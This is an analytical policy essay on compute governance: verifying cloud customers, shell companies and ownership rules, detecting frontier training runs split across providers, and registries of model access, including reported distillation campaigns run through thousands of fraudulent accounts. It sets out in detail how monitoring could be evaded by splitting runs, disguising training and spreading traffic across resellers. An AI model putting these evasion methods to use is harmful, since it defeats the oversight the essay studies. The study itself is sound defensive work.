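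Verification catches invented companies but not shell companies, which exist legally but do little or no business of their own. A shell company passes a check of its incorporation papers because they are genuine. The warning signs are in its business. For example, a company formed two months ago, with three employees and no product, has no obvious use for 16,000 chips or source for the $35 million to rent them.

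Orders of this size normally go through a sales team, which will want to know whether the customer can pay. That is of limited help, because a shell company with a rich owner can pay. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could also make spot checks on companies, which would be feasible because few customers would be large enough to need them. An inspector who visits an office can learn things that no document contains.

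### Account holders and owners

If a provider checks only the company that holds the account, four subsidiaries of one developer will count as four customers. Recording each company's beneficial owners can reveal that the subsidiaries are related. US rules define a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it.

Each test catches some owners that the other misses. If five partners each own 20 percent, none of them is a beneficial owner by size of stake, but whoever runs the company is one by control. Neither test works if the listed owner is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship on another person's behalf, and the provider believes the listing. The provider then misses the link between the accounts, and may discover it only when the supposed owner cannot explain the business or when several unrelated owners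 turn out to take advice from the same person.

Ownership checks can also wrongly link separate customers. An investor with 30 percent of each of two rival AI companies is a beneficial owner of both, although the companies may share no staff, data or models. If the registry added their use together, both might have to register even if neither would have to on its own. This error is easy to spot because the companies have different directors and purposes, and they will probably complain. When two customers share an owner, it therefore makes sense to ask whether they are working on the same model before adding up their use.

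### The 50 percent rule

US export controls show what can happen when the law sets a percentage threshold for ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of companies and other parties that exporters need a license to supply with certain goods. Historically, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiary unless it was also on the list. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that some companies got around the lists by forming affiliates under other names.

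In September 2025, the bureau's Affiliates Rule, or 50 percent rule, extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. Stakes held by different listed parties are added together, and ownership through intermediate companies also counts. The table applies this test to five cases, using the description of the rule in the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

| What listed parties hold in the customer | Does the rule cover the customer? |
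|---|---|
| Stakes of 30 and 20 percent | Yes |
| Stakes of 30 and 19 percent | No |
| 49 percent and the right to appoint most of the board | Not automatically |
| Half of a foreign parent that owns half of the customer | Yes, though the indirect share is only 25 percent |
| 49 percent of a parent that owns all of the customer | No |

A listed company that sells one percentage point of a subsidiary can take it outside the 50 percent rule while keeping control through board seats or contracts. In the fourth and fifth cases, the rule covers the customer with the smaller listed share and leaves out the one with the larger, because coverage depends on whether ownership reaches 50 percent at each company in the chain.

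The bureau requires an exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake, but cannot find out whether it reaches 50 percent, to resolve the question, get a license or confirm that an exception applies. This should discourage owners from keeping the size of their stakes unclear. The requirement does not address a stake that is openly 49 percent, although the National Law Review notes that such ties may still call for closer checks.

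Nobody has had much chance to observe how owners respond, because the rule was in force for only six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025, under a trade truce with China. The rule was due to take effect again in November 2026, but on November 9 the bureau extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, when the extended truce also ends. The two governments may extend both again.

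A computing registry would face the same problem if it treated two companies as one customer only when one owner held at least half of each. A developer with 49 percent of each of four companies would appear as four customers. Adding a test of control, as in the definition of a beneficial owner, would catch some of these arrangements. But control is harder to establish than a percentage because it may depend on a loan, a private contract or a family relationship that isn't recorded in any share register. A drafter could set a low ownership threshold, such as 25 percent, for questioning customers about who controls them, and let an official decide from the answers whether to combine them.

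### The rise and retreat of the US ownership register

A provider or authority checking who owns a customer needs something to compare the customer's answer with. Several countries have set up beneficial-ownership registers, in which companies must name the people who own or control them. Egan and Heim expected the US register, which was about to open when they wrote, to make shell companies less of a problem for their scheme.

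Congress had created that register through the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, began collecting reports in January 2024, and tens of millions of companies had to file. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), federal courts in Texas interrupted the reporting in late 2024 and early 2025. In March 2025, two weeks after reporting resumed, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against US citizens or domestic companies, and an interim rule then exempted them.

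On August 11, 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that a foreign business may be able to avoid reporting by forming a US company, though it would still face other kinds of scrutiny. In October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. The states and the District also argue that deleting the data would break federal recordkeeping rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

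None of this measures how accurate the register was, because companies supplied the information themselves, and a shell company willing to lie to a provider could have told FinCEN the same lie. The number of reports would show how many companies complied, but not how many had named a nominee. To find that out, investigators would have to independently trace the owners of a random sample of companies. US companies had to report for only about 14 months, with interruptions, so the register is better evidence that a government can withdraw such a database than that the database exposes shell companies.

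A domestic customer can name its owners to a computing registry in the United States, but the authority will have no comprehensive federal register to check them against. A separate rule still requires banks to ask companies about their owners, though Morrison Foerster report that FinCEN loosened it in February 2026. A bank may now limit its checks to when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for them. Bank records may therefore miss a change of ownership after the account opens. A drafter who wants reliable ownership data would do better to make large computing customers report changes directly than to assume that another agency will have a record of them.

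### Customers of resellers

A reseller rents chips in bulk and sells the time to others. If a registry lists only the provider's direct customers, it wrongly links a reseller's thousand small clients and shows them as one very large user. A developer who buys from three resellers may not appear in it at all.

The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 export rule both cover more than the direct customer. But a reseller has a commercial reason not to name its clients to the provider, because the provider could then sell to them directly. Resellers could avoid that risk by sending their client lists to the authority instead.

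Listing both levels creates a new problem. A provider reports 10 million chip-hours sold to a reseller, and the reseller reports the same 10 million sold to its clients, so the registry counts them twice unless someone marks the reseller's entry as a resale. The duplication is useful as a check, though:

chip-hours bought = chip-hours resold + own use + unused time

If a reseller bought 10 million chip-hours and can account for only 7 million, the authority knows that 3 million are missing and which reseller to ask about them. Comparing totals will not expose a reseller that reports the right number of hours under false client names.

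### Matching the entries

Even honest customers are hard to match by name. One provider may write "Limited" where another writes "Ltd", and a Chinese or Arabic name can have several spellings in English. Strict matching misses these links, but loosening it joins different companies that have similar names.

The number of false links grows much faster than the registry, because software has to compare every pair of entries. A registry with n customers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose loose matching wrongly joins one pair in 100,000. With 200 customers there are 19,900 pairs, so the registry will probably contain no false links. With 10,000 customers there are about 50 million pairs and about 500 false links, and an official would have to examine each one. Name matching may therefore be good enough for a registry of the largest customers but unworkable for one with a low threshold.

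A shared identifier avoids most of these mistakes. If every provider records the same tax or company number for a company, its entries match even when its name is spelled differently. The main remaining error is failing to link separate companies formed by the same developer, since a developer who forms four companies receives four valid numbers. To link them, the registry also needs identifiers for the people behind the companies.

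Under the US ownership register, a person could apply for a FinCEN identifier and give companies the number to report in place of personal details. US persons no longer have to update the information behind their identifiers, but according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, others must report changes within 30 days. Two entries with the same number still match if that information is out of date, but the person behind them is harder to find. Providers can at least see when a number is missing or has the wrong format, and refuse service until the customer corrects it.

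### Small hosts and privacy

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the 2024 proposal's definition of an infrastructure service had no "coherent and rational scope" and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" program would require. It also argued that the proposal didn't account for how little some companies can learn about their customers. It wanted the Department to first promote industry-vetted programs against abuse.

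These objections are strongest for small companies. A host that rents out ordinary web servers would have had to build an identity program even though none of its machines could train a frontier model. Banking gives some idea of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, although banks have far more customers to check than a computing registry would.

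The privacy objection is that companies would have to hand over birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers for people who aren't suspected of anything, and that someone would have to keep those records secure. FinCEN's reasons for ending domestic ownership reports included privacy, the burden on companies and the availability of the information elsewhere. Opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act also argued that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A federal appeals court rejected that argument against the act as a whole in December 2025, and the Supreme Court has yet to decide whether to hear the case.

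Egan and Heim warn that requirements that expose customers' confidential work would anger the industry, and that strict rules in one country could lead privacy-conscious customers to move to another. Their scheme therefore uses chip-hours and the type of cluster a customer orders, and gives providers no access to code or data.

One answer to the complaint that customer checks are burdensome is that only a handful of customers would need full ones. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing can handle the paperwork, and it has already given its bank most of the same information. This is a good answer to the concerns of small web hosts, which would have no customers above the threshold for full checks. It is less convincing for a registry meant to detect splitting, because customers who split a run do so to stay below that threshold. Without reliable identities for those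 customers, the registry cannot add up their use.

A lighter check at the lower of two thresholds would need much less information. The provider could verify a company number and an identifier for each person who controls the company, and leave home addresses and funding for the full check. Egan and Heim expected customers to fall into two groups, one using far less than the threshold and the other well above it. If they are right, the lighter check could start not far below the threshold and still affect few companies, and the few customers between the two groups would merit closer review. They made that forecast in 2023, however, and more customers will fall between the groups as computing gets cheaper. A developer could also split its use into smaller shares to avoid the lighter check, but it would have to set up more companies.

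## Adding up use across providers

An authority that knows which accounts belong to one customer can add up their use, but it still has to decide what to add. Suppose a company trains a model at one provider, runs a finished model for the public at a second and simulates molecules at a third. Its total could pass 10^26 FLOP without any training run coming close. But if the authority leaves out the wrong jobs, it may miss a training run that the company split across providers. It therefore needs to know how much computing each job used and what kind of work it was.

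Heim and colleagues call these two measurements compute accounting and workload classification. They think providers can probably do both for very large jobs without reading a customer's code or data.

### How much computing a customer used

A provider can make a theoretical estimate of training compute by applying the hardware formula to its billing records and assuming a utilization. An empirical estimate replaces that assumption with measurements, such as how busy each chip's cores were or how much data passed through its memory. Power draw can also help, although it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

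Whether a law counts peak or actual operations can decide whether a customer has to register. In the four-provider example, each provider supplies 16,000 H100s for 90 days. At peak speed, those chips could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold of 10^26. At 40 percent utilization, they perform 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. A law that counted peak operations would cover all four shares without any exchange of records. But it would in effect lower the threshold to 4 × 10^25 for everyone who runs chips at 40 percent, so more customers would have to register.

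Either way, the total is only an upper limit on the compute used for any single job. That limit is useful even if nobody knows what the job was, since a customer whose total is 10^23 FLOP can't have trained a model that took 10^26.

Heim and colleagues asked providers what they collect, and considered how far a customer could distort it:

| Data | Examples | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
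| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Hardly, if at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Measurements of each chip | Use of cores and memory | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | Providers do not normally collect it |

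Providers already hold the first three kinds, and some also hold the fourth. They also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, which can help show whether machines elsewhere worked on the same job. The amounts in these records are more reliable than the names, so a registry that adds up chip-hours accurately can still attribute them to the wrong customers.

Provider records are weakest where a developer trains on its own chips. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider and the customer are then practically the same company and have a reason to collude. For such cases, they suggest whistleblower protection or direct inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates provider records as ready for use today but notes that they leave out privately owned clusters.

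### What the chips were doing

The type of job matters because most compute thresholds apply to only one type. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing training thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on inference (running a finished model). Under such a law, 5 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider may count in full or not at all, depending on whether it was used for training or inference.

A large training job has a recognizable pattern. Heim and colleagues expect it to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A provider could measure chip use and traffic, then identify such jobs using thresholds set by hand or software trained on known examples. It could also ask customers what they are doing and check their answers against the measurements. Heim and colleagues recommend combining these methods and following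 up when the software is unsure.

Early results were encouraging but came from easy conditions. Software trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI jobs across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial jobs would be more varied, because researchers had mostly run the jobs in such collections themselves, on few types of hardware. They also think that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

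Training is harder to detect when a customer disguises it as other work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that nobody had systematically tested classification under deliberate evasion. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reported such a test on about 1,400 jobs, some ordinary and some disguised. The researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Their software was right about 98 percent of the time and misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. It did less well against the hardest disguises when they were new to it, but learned to recognize them once it had examples.

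There is reason to expect some success, because training physically requires about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Of every six FLOP used in training, four go to correcting the parameters, and inference skips those. A customer can spread out the energy use or mix it with other work, but can't train without it.

The test conditions were far from those a registry would face. The researchers ran their own jobs on machines with at most eight chips, whereas each share in the four-provider example runs on 16,000. The readings must also be genuine. A provider controls the machines it rents out and can usually vouch for their readings, but a developer with its own data center could alter the readings before anyone else saw them. The researchers conclude that chips in a developer's own data center would need tamper-resistant hardware.

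Other signs of training are less promising or further off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the number format chips use is unlikely to distinguish training from inference reliably, since some developers now train with the same short number formats they use for inference. Checking whether a model's parameters change in memory would be more direct, because training changes them repeatedly, but the paper estimates that this method could take up to three years to develop.

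### Five assumptions

Seferis and Fist combine the two measurements in a method for finding split training runs. They start from five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record the hardware, duration, traffic and similar measurements of each job while respecting the customer's privacy.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
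4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, using identifiers in place of legal names.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The second assumption has the most support, since providers collect most of these data for their own purposes. The third is true of honest customers but doubtful for customers trying to evade the rules, who can use shell companies and nominee owners. Seferis and Fist argue that a provider essentially knows who runs each job because it collects names, payment cards and internet addresses. But according to Heim and colleagues, these details are the easiest for a customer to fake.

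The fourth assumption needs governments to act. Seferis and Fist say that exchanging records is technically easy and that the main obstacle is political and legal, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. They suggest that providers might start voluntarily. There was little sign of this a year before that paper was published, when Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with the risk of splitting.

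Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers in the first assumption is not significant. The reporting system could handle 20 companies as well as ten, but the number matters for deterrence because a developer with more providers to choose from can split its use into smaller shares.

### Screening each job

The method has two stages. In the first, software sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares that a job is training, the software labels it as training. Otherwise, the software compares the job's total compute, its throughput and the bandwidth between machines (how much data they can exchange per second) with a limit for each. A job over all three limits counts as training, a job over one or two counts as potentially training, and a job under all three counts as non-training.

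The limit on total compute has to be well below the legal threshold because it is meant to find parts of a run. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist propose a limit of 10^24. Each share in the four-provider example would exceed that limit in less than two days. The reporting duty they propose would therefore cover customers far below the level at which anyone has to register, much like the two-threshold arrangement, in which providers keep basic records on smaller customers.

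Their case for the screen is that a customer can add false activity to a training job but can't remove the computing and traffic that the training needs. Fake user requests might make the job look like inference, for example, but they wouldn't lower its totals, so a job that exceeds the limits would still exceed them.

This works because the screen is crude. It would also flag nearly all large inference services as potential training jobs. It may flag jobs much smaller than 10^24 FLOP too, since one measurement over the limit is enough and the clusters that providers rent out for AI usually have fast connections between machines. Seferis and Fist prefer such errors to missing a dangerous run. They expect the false alarms to be tolerable because few companies can afford frontier training. But at Erben and colleagues' estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, a job of 10^24 FLOP costs only about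 $700,000, which far more companies can afford.

### Summing the jobs

In the second stage, the software takes one customer's identity and a list of that customer's jobs, including those that have not yet started. It keeps the ones that may be training and looks for combinations that could belong to a single run:

- For jobs that follow one another, it adds up their compute and divides the sum by the total time to get their combined throughput.
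- For jobs that run at the same time, it does the same if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
- It then repeats the calculation for mixtures of the two.

If the combined compute reaches the legal threshold, or the combined throughput reaches its own limit, the software marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose the developer in the four-provider example used its real name everywhere. Its compute use could then be added up without anyone seeing the model. If the providers ran their parts one after another, the total would reach 10^26 FLOP when the second one finished, halfway through the run. If they worked in parallel and exchanged enough data, the software would add all four jobs together and get 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

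If the developer appeared under four names, the software would run once for each name and never combine them. The method assumes the customer's identity is already known, so it doesn't solve the problem of matching identities.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming, at least when checking treaties, that one actor may be coordinating the jobs of all of a provider's customers. An authority could apply Seferis and Fist's sums to groups of customers, but the number of groups quickly becomes unmanageable. Among 2,000 customers there are more than 600 billion groups of four. Many groups would exceed the threshold simply because they contained several large companies. The authority would need another reason to group particular customers, such as heavy traffic between their jobs or a shared director.

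Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible. They reason that their method would catch each kind of evasion they consider if the assumptions hold, but they did not measure how often it detects evasion or raises false alarms. Their argument is good evidence that providers' systems contain the necessary information. It remains unknown how well an authority could pick out one split run among thousands of ordinary jobs.

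### The throughput check on four providers

The most effective part of the method for the four-provider example doesn't involve adding anything up. Seferis and Fist would set the throughput limit so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 FLOP and three years, which is 9.47 × 10^7 seconds, the limit is:

10^26 ÷ (9.47 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

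Each provider in the example supplies 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or 7.78 × 10^6 seconds:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second

Each provider would see a customer at six times the limit and could flag the account without help from the others, whatever name it was under. If the customer used the providers in turn, each would host the whole run for about three weeks, at 24 times the limit. A throughput limit at each provider would be enough to detect a run this large and this fast, even without a central registry.

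A developer could try to stay below the limit by dividing the run among more identities. The whole run uses about 2.57 × 10^19 operations per second, 24.3 times the limit, so the developer would need at least 25 identities. If fewer than ten providers could host the shares, at least one would have three or more of these identities as customers, all running similar jobs at the same time.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because one of 25 shares needs only about 2,600 H100s, and many more companies can supply those than can host a whole frontier run. The number 25 also assumes that the run takes 90 days. If the developer took the full 18 months that the fifth assumption allows, the run would need about a sixth of the throughput, and five identities would be enough to keep each one under the limit. The throughput check is therefore strong against a fast run but much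 weaker against a slow one, for which the authority still has to link the identities and add up their use.

A lower limit would catch slower runs, but the limit is already low by commercial standards. It corresponds to about 2,600 H100s at 40 percent utilization, which would cost roughly $23 million a year at Erben and colleagues' rate. A company with a popular chatbot could use that much compute every day without training anything. Halving the limit would double the number of identities a split run needs, but would also cover more such companies.

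### When the sites exchange little data

For jobs that run in parallel, Seferis and Fist would add up only those that exchange enough data. They would set the threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a model with 400 billion parameters of two bytes each, one full exchange would be 800 gigabytes, and 100,000 exchanges would total 80 million gigabytes. Ordinary customers would rarely move that much data between two providers.

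Low-communication training reduces this figure. A 500-fold cut, like the one in the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, would leave 160,000 gigabytes over the whole run. They argue that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a large and detectable amount, and that it would travel at regular intervals, but Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask this pattern. Kryś and colleagues agree that a provider might detect parallel splitting from how much data a cluster exchanges and with which addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information.

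The technique has also been used to train larger models than the ones on which Seferis and Fist based their doubts. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the largest published run of this kind at about 73 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That model is more than ten times the size of a billion-parameter model, but the run used only about a hundredth of the compute in one provider's share of the example. Any prediction about whether the method would work at 10^26 FLOP is therefore an extrapolation.

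Traffic is becoming a less reliable sign of evasion for another reason. Seferis and Fist treat a training job that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious, but Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across several data centers. As more developers do this, an authority that flagged all such traffic would increasingly flag companies that weren't evading the rules, including some that had already declared their runs.

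Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if parallel jobs needed to exchange almost nothing. The problem would be harder still if each job could also be small. They recommend that governments watch the research closely and say that such jobs might make checks built into the hardware necessary.

Low-communication training interferes most with adding up a customer's use when identity checks have already failed. If all the jobs are under one verified identity, the authority can drop the data test and add up everything the customer runs at the same time. This will sometimes combine unrelated jobs, but an inquiry can separate them. If the jobs are under different names, traffic between them may be the only sign in the providers' records that connects them.

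Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total amount of computing, as Kryś and colleagues stress, so somebody still has to supply the chips and bill for them. *The Closing Window* discusses three options for governments if developers learn to train dangerous models across many small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could monitor smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive. They could ask internet companies to look for suspicious transfers, though a competent adversary might get around this. Or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies. Only the first option would change a registry, and it amounts to lowering the threshold.

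### How many flags would be real

Splitting is likely to be rare among large customers, which makes false alarms a serious problem even for an accurate test. Suppose a registry covers 2,000 large customers and one of them is splitting a run. The screening software has a 90 percent chance of flagging that customer and a 5 percent chance of flagging each of the others. On average, it will produce 0.9 correct flags and 100 false ones:

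0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.009

Only about one in 110 flagged companies is splitting its use across providers. The next table shows how this changes with a shorter register or a better test, still assuming one splitter and a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

| Large customers | False-alarm rate | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 percent | 100 | 1 in 110 |
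| 2,000 | 1 percent | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| 200 | 5 percent | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 200 | 1 percent | 2 | 1 in 3 |

The number of customers matters as much as the quality of the software. Raising the threshold until only 200 customers remain would help about twice as much as cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. However, it would also let larger shares of split use go unnoticed.

These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for a whole registry. Published error rates for classification software come from samples of single jobs, but a large customer runs many jobs. If the software wrongly flagged 3 percent of jobs, and its mistakes were independent, a customer with 50 harmless jobs would have a 78 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice the mistakes would probably cluster, because a company whose work resembles training will look that way every time.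 Most customers would then avoid false flags, while a few would be flagged repeatedly.

The software can also mistake a disguised job for a harmless one. A 90 percent detection rate might be realistic for a careless developer but far too high for one who has studied the limits. Each disguised job the software clears drops out of the sum, so an authority could miss a split run because the software misjudged only one or two of its parts.

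### What an inquiry has to add

Only about one in 110 flags is a real case, so a flag can justify a closer look but not an accusation. Even to make guilt as likely as innocence, an inquiry has to find evidence that is more than 100 times as likely to turn up for a splitter as for an honest customer. A second test with the same 90 and 5 percent rates falls well short. If its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about one in seven of the customers who failed both would be a splitter. A third such test would raise the share to about three in four, but the real splitter would have had a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of the three.

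The condition that errors be unrelated is hard to meet. A company that fails the first test because its work resembles training will probably fail any other test that uses the same power and traffic measurements, so the inquiry needs evidence from other sources.

One source is the customer's account of its work. A company that runs a chatbot can show that it has enough users and income to match its computing. If a company says it was training a small model, the authority can ask for the model's size and the amount of training data, then compare the compute these imply with the compute the company used. Suppose a customer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and reports a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Egan and Heim thought that experiments could bring a project's total to as much as four times the final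 run, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP here, which would still leave more than half of the customer's computing unexplained.

An inspector with access to the model can count its parameters, but confirming how much data went into it is harder. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that an inspector can later repeat short stretches and check whether the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies this "proof of training" as still needing research. It gives the same rating to secure hardware that would let a customer prove facts about a job without revealing the code, because current versions cannot cover the many chips of a frontier run. Physical inspection is ready now but takes a lot of labor, which is a reason to keep the list of flagged customers short.

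Records from other providers are probably the most useful evidence against splitting, because part of a split job may look like a complete job at one provider but have an obvious counterpart at another. Investigators could ask whether a similar job started elsewhere on the same day, whether one job ended as another began, or whether data moved from one cluster to the other. They would ask only about 100 flagged customers rather than all 2,000, so providers would disclose less about the rest. An authority would need the legal power to demand answers, including from providers that had seen nothing suspicious among their own customers.

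Inquiries would also need to be quick. If each one takes one investigator two weeks, a team of ten would need 20 weeks to work through 100 flags, and the run in the example lasts less than 13. The team could start with the flags showing the highest throughput, since those runs will finish first. It could also keep a record of cleared customers so that the same harmless job doesn't return to the list each month. Clearances should expire, because otherwise anyone with a run to hide would have reason to seek out a cleared customer as a partner.

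## Registering access to powerful models

The checks described so far apply to people who rent chips. To cover people who only buy access to a finished model, an authority needs a record of model accounts. The usage threshold for this record is hard to choose because a person may be able to do harm with very little use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that somebody used Claude, the company's AI model, to write a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory. The research concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and its results could help someone weaken such a virus or preserve its ability to cause disease. Writing the application took about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so Anthropic could learn nothing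 about this customer from the account's total use.

Several companies sell models of similar ability, and the same model may be available from its developer, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models under a single account. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. The developer may then know how many requests an aggregator sent without knowing who wrote them.

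Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and use the model without an account. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that malicious users may turn to these models as they improve. A small model can sometimes match a larger one by doing more computing for each answer, which narrows the gap between the models a registry could cover and those it could not.

A volume threshold makes more sense against people who want to copy a model, because copying takes a great many answers.

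### Copying through many accounts

The usual way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but it is an abuse for a company to distill a rival's model without permission.

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it says the developers used resellers that spread their traffic over accounts with Anthropic and outside cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other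 customers' requests.

Larger campaigns followed. In September, Anthropic reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract its models' reasoning. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ferma la distillazione illecita*, OpenAI counted more than 16,000 requests of one type from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users. Google had published a tracker of such threats earlier in the year.

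Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts shows how little each account needed to do:

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, total | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | About 4 |

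The averages don't show how use varied between accounts, and OpenAI's users may have made other requests that did not fit the pattern. Even so, a per-account threshold would have worked badly. If companies had to report every account with more than 1,000 exchanges, 24,000 accounts could make up to 24 million exchanges without being reported, more than the three developers' combined total. Lowering the threshold to 100 would reduce that maximum to 2.4 million, but the registry would then include anyone who used a chatbot a few times a day for a month or two.

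Linking the accounts first would help with the largest campaigns, but less with DeepSeek's, because 150,000 exchanges is not much for a business. Anthropic also describes a dating-app operator whose software exchanged about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, roughly 15 times DeepSeek's total. That operator was running a fraud, but an honest company with a popular chatbot could easily exchange as many.

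### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Anthropic looked for coordination between accounts and found that those it attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. It used technical data attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

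The content of the requests was another signal. One request to analyze some data may look harmless, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability, it looks like someone is collecting training data.

A usage registry would contain few of these signals if it held only names and totals. Sending the text of requests to an authority would supply the missing signals but greatly reduce privacy, since most of that text would come from innocent customers. A less intrusive registry could require each company to link accounts itself and report groups that appeared to act together. The authority could then compare a few hundred groups instead of millions of accounts.

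A registry would also have to work quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The campaign against OpenAI peaked for two days and was over by July 28, so quarterly reports to a registry would have revealed it only after it ended.

### How strong the evidence is

Most of what the public knows about these campaigns comes from the companies that say they were victims. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three developers had responded publicly to Anthropic's allegations or answered requests for comment. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, but its post does not include account records outsiders could check. Anthropic also competes with the developers it accused, and it used the post to argue for export controls on chips.

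The NSA, CISA and FBI later supported the general allegation. They named the same three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that these developers spread their activity over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. This support is important, though the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data. Their advisory also appears to be wrong in listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

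OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible for the July campaign. It linked the largest group of requests to people associated with Moonshot but could not confirm that a single actor was behind all of them. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

The evidence that large groups of accounts acted together is therefore stronger than the evidence about who controlled them. Two rival companies saw similar patterns on their own systems, and a company can observe coordination without knowing who is behind it. A registry that imposed penalties would also need to identify who controlled the accounts.

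### After the bans

The Alibaba campaign used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so treating each pool as a single customer would have grouped separate companies together.

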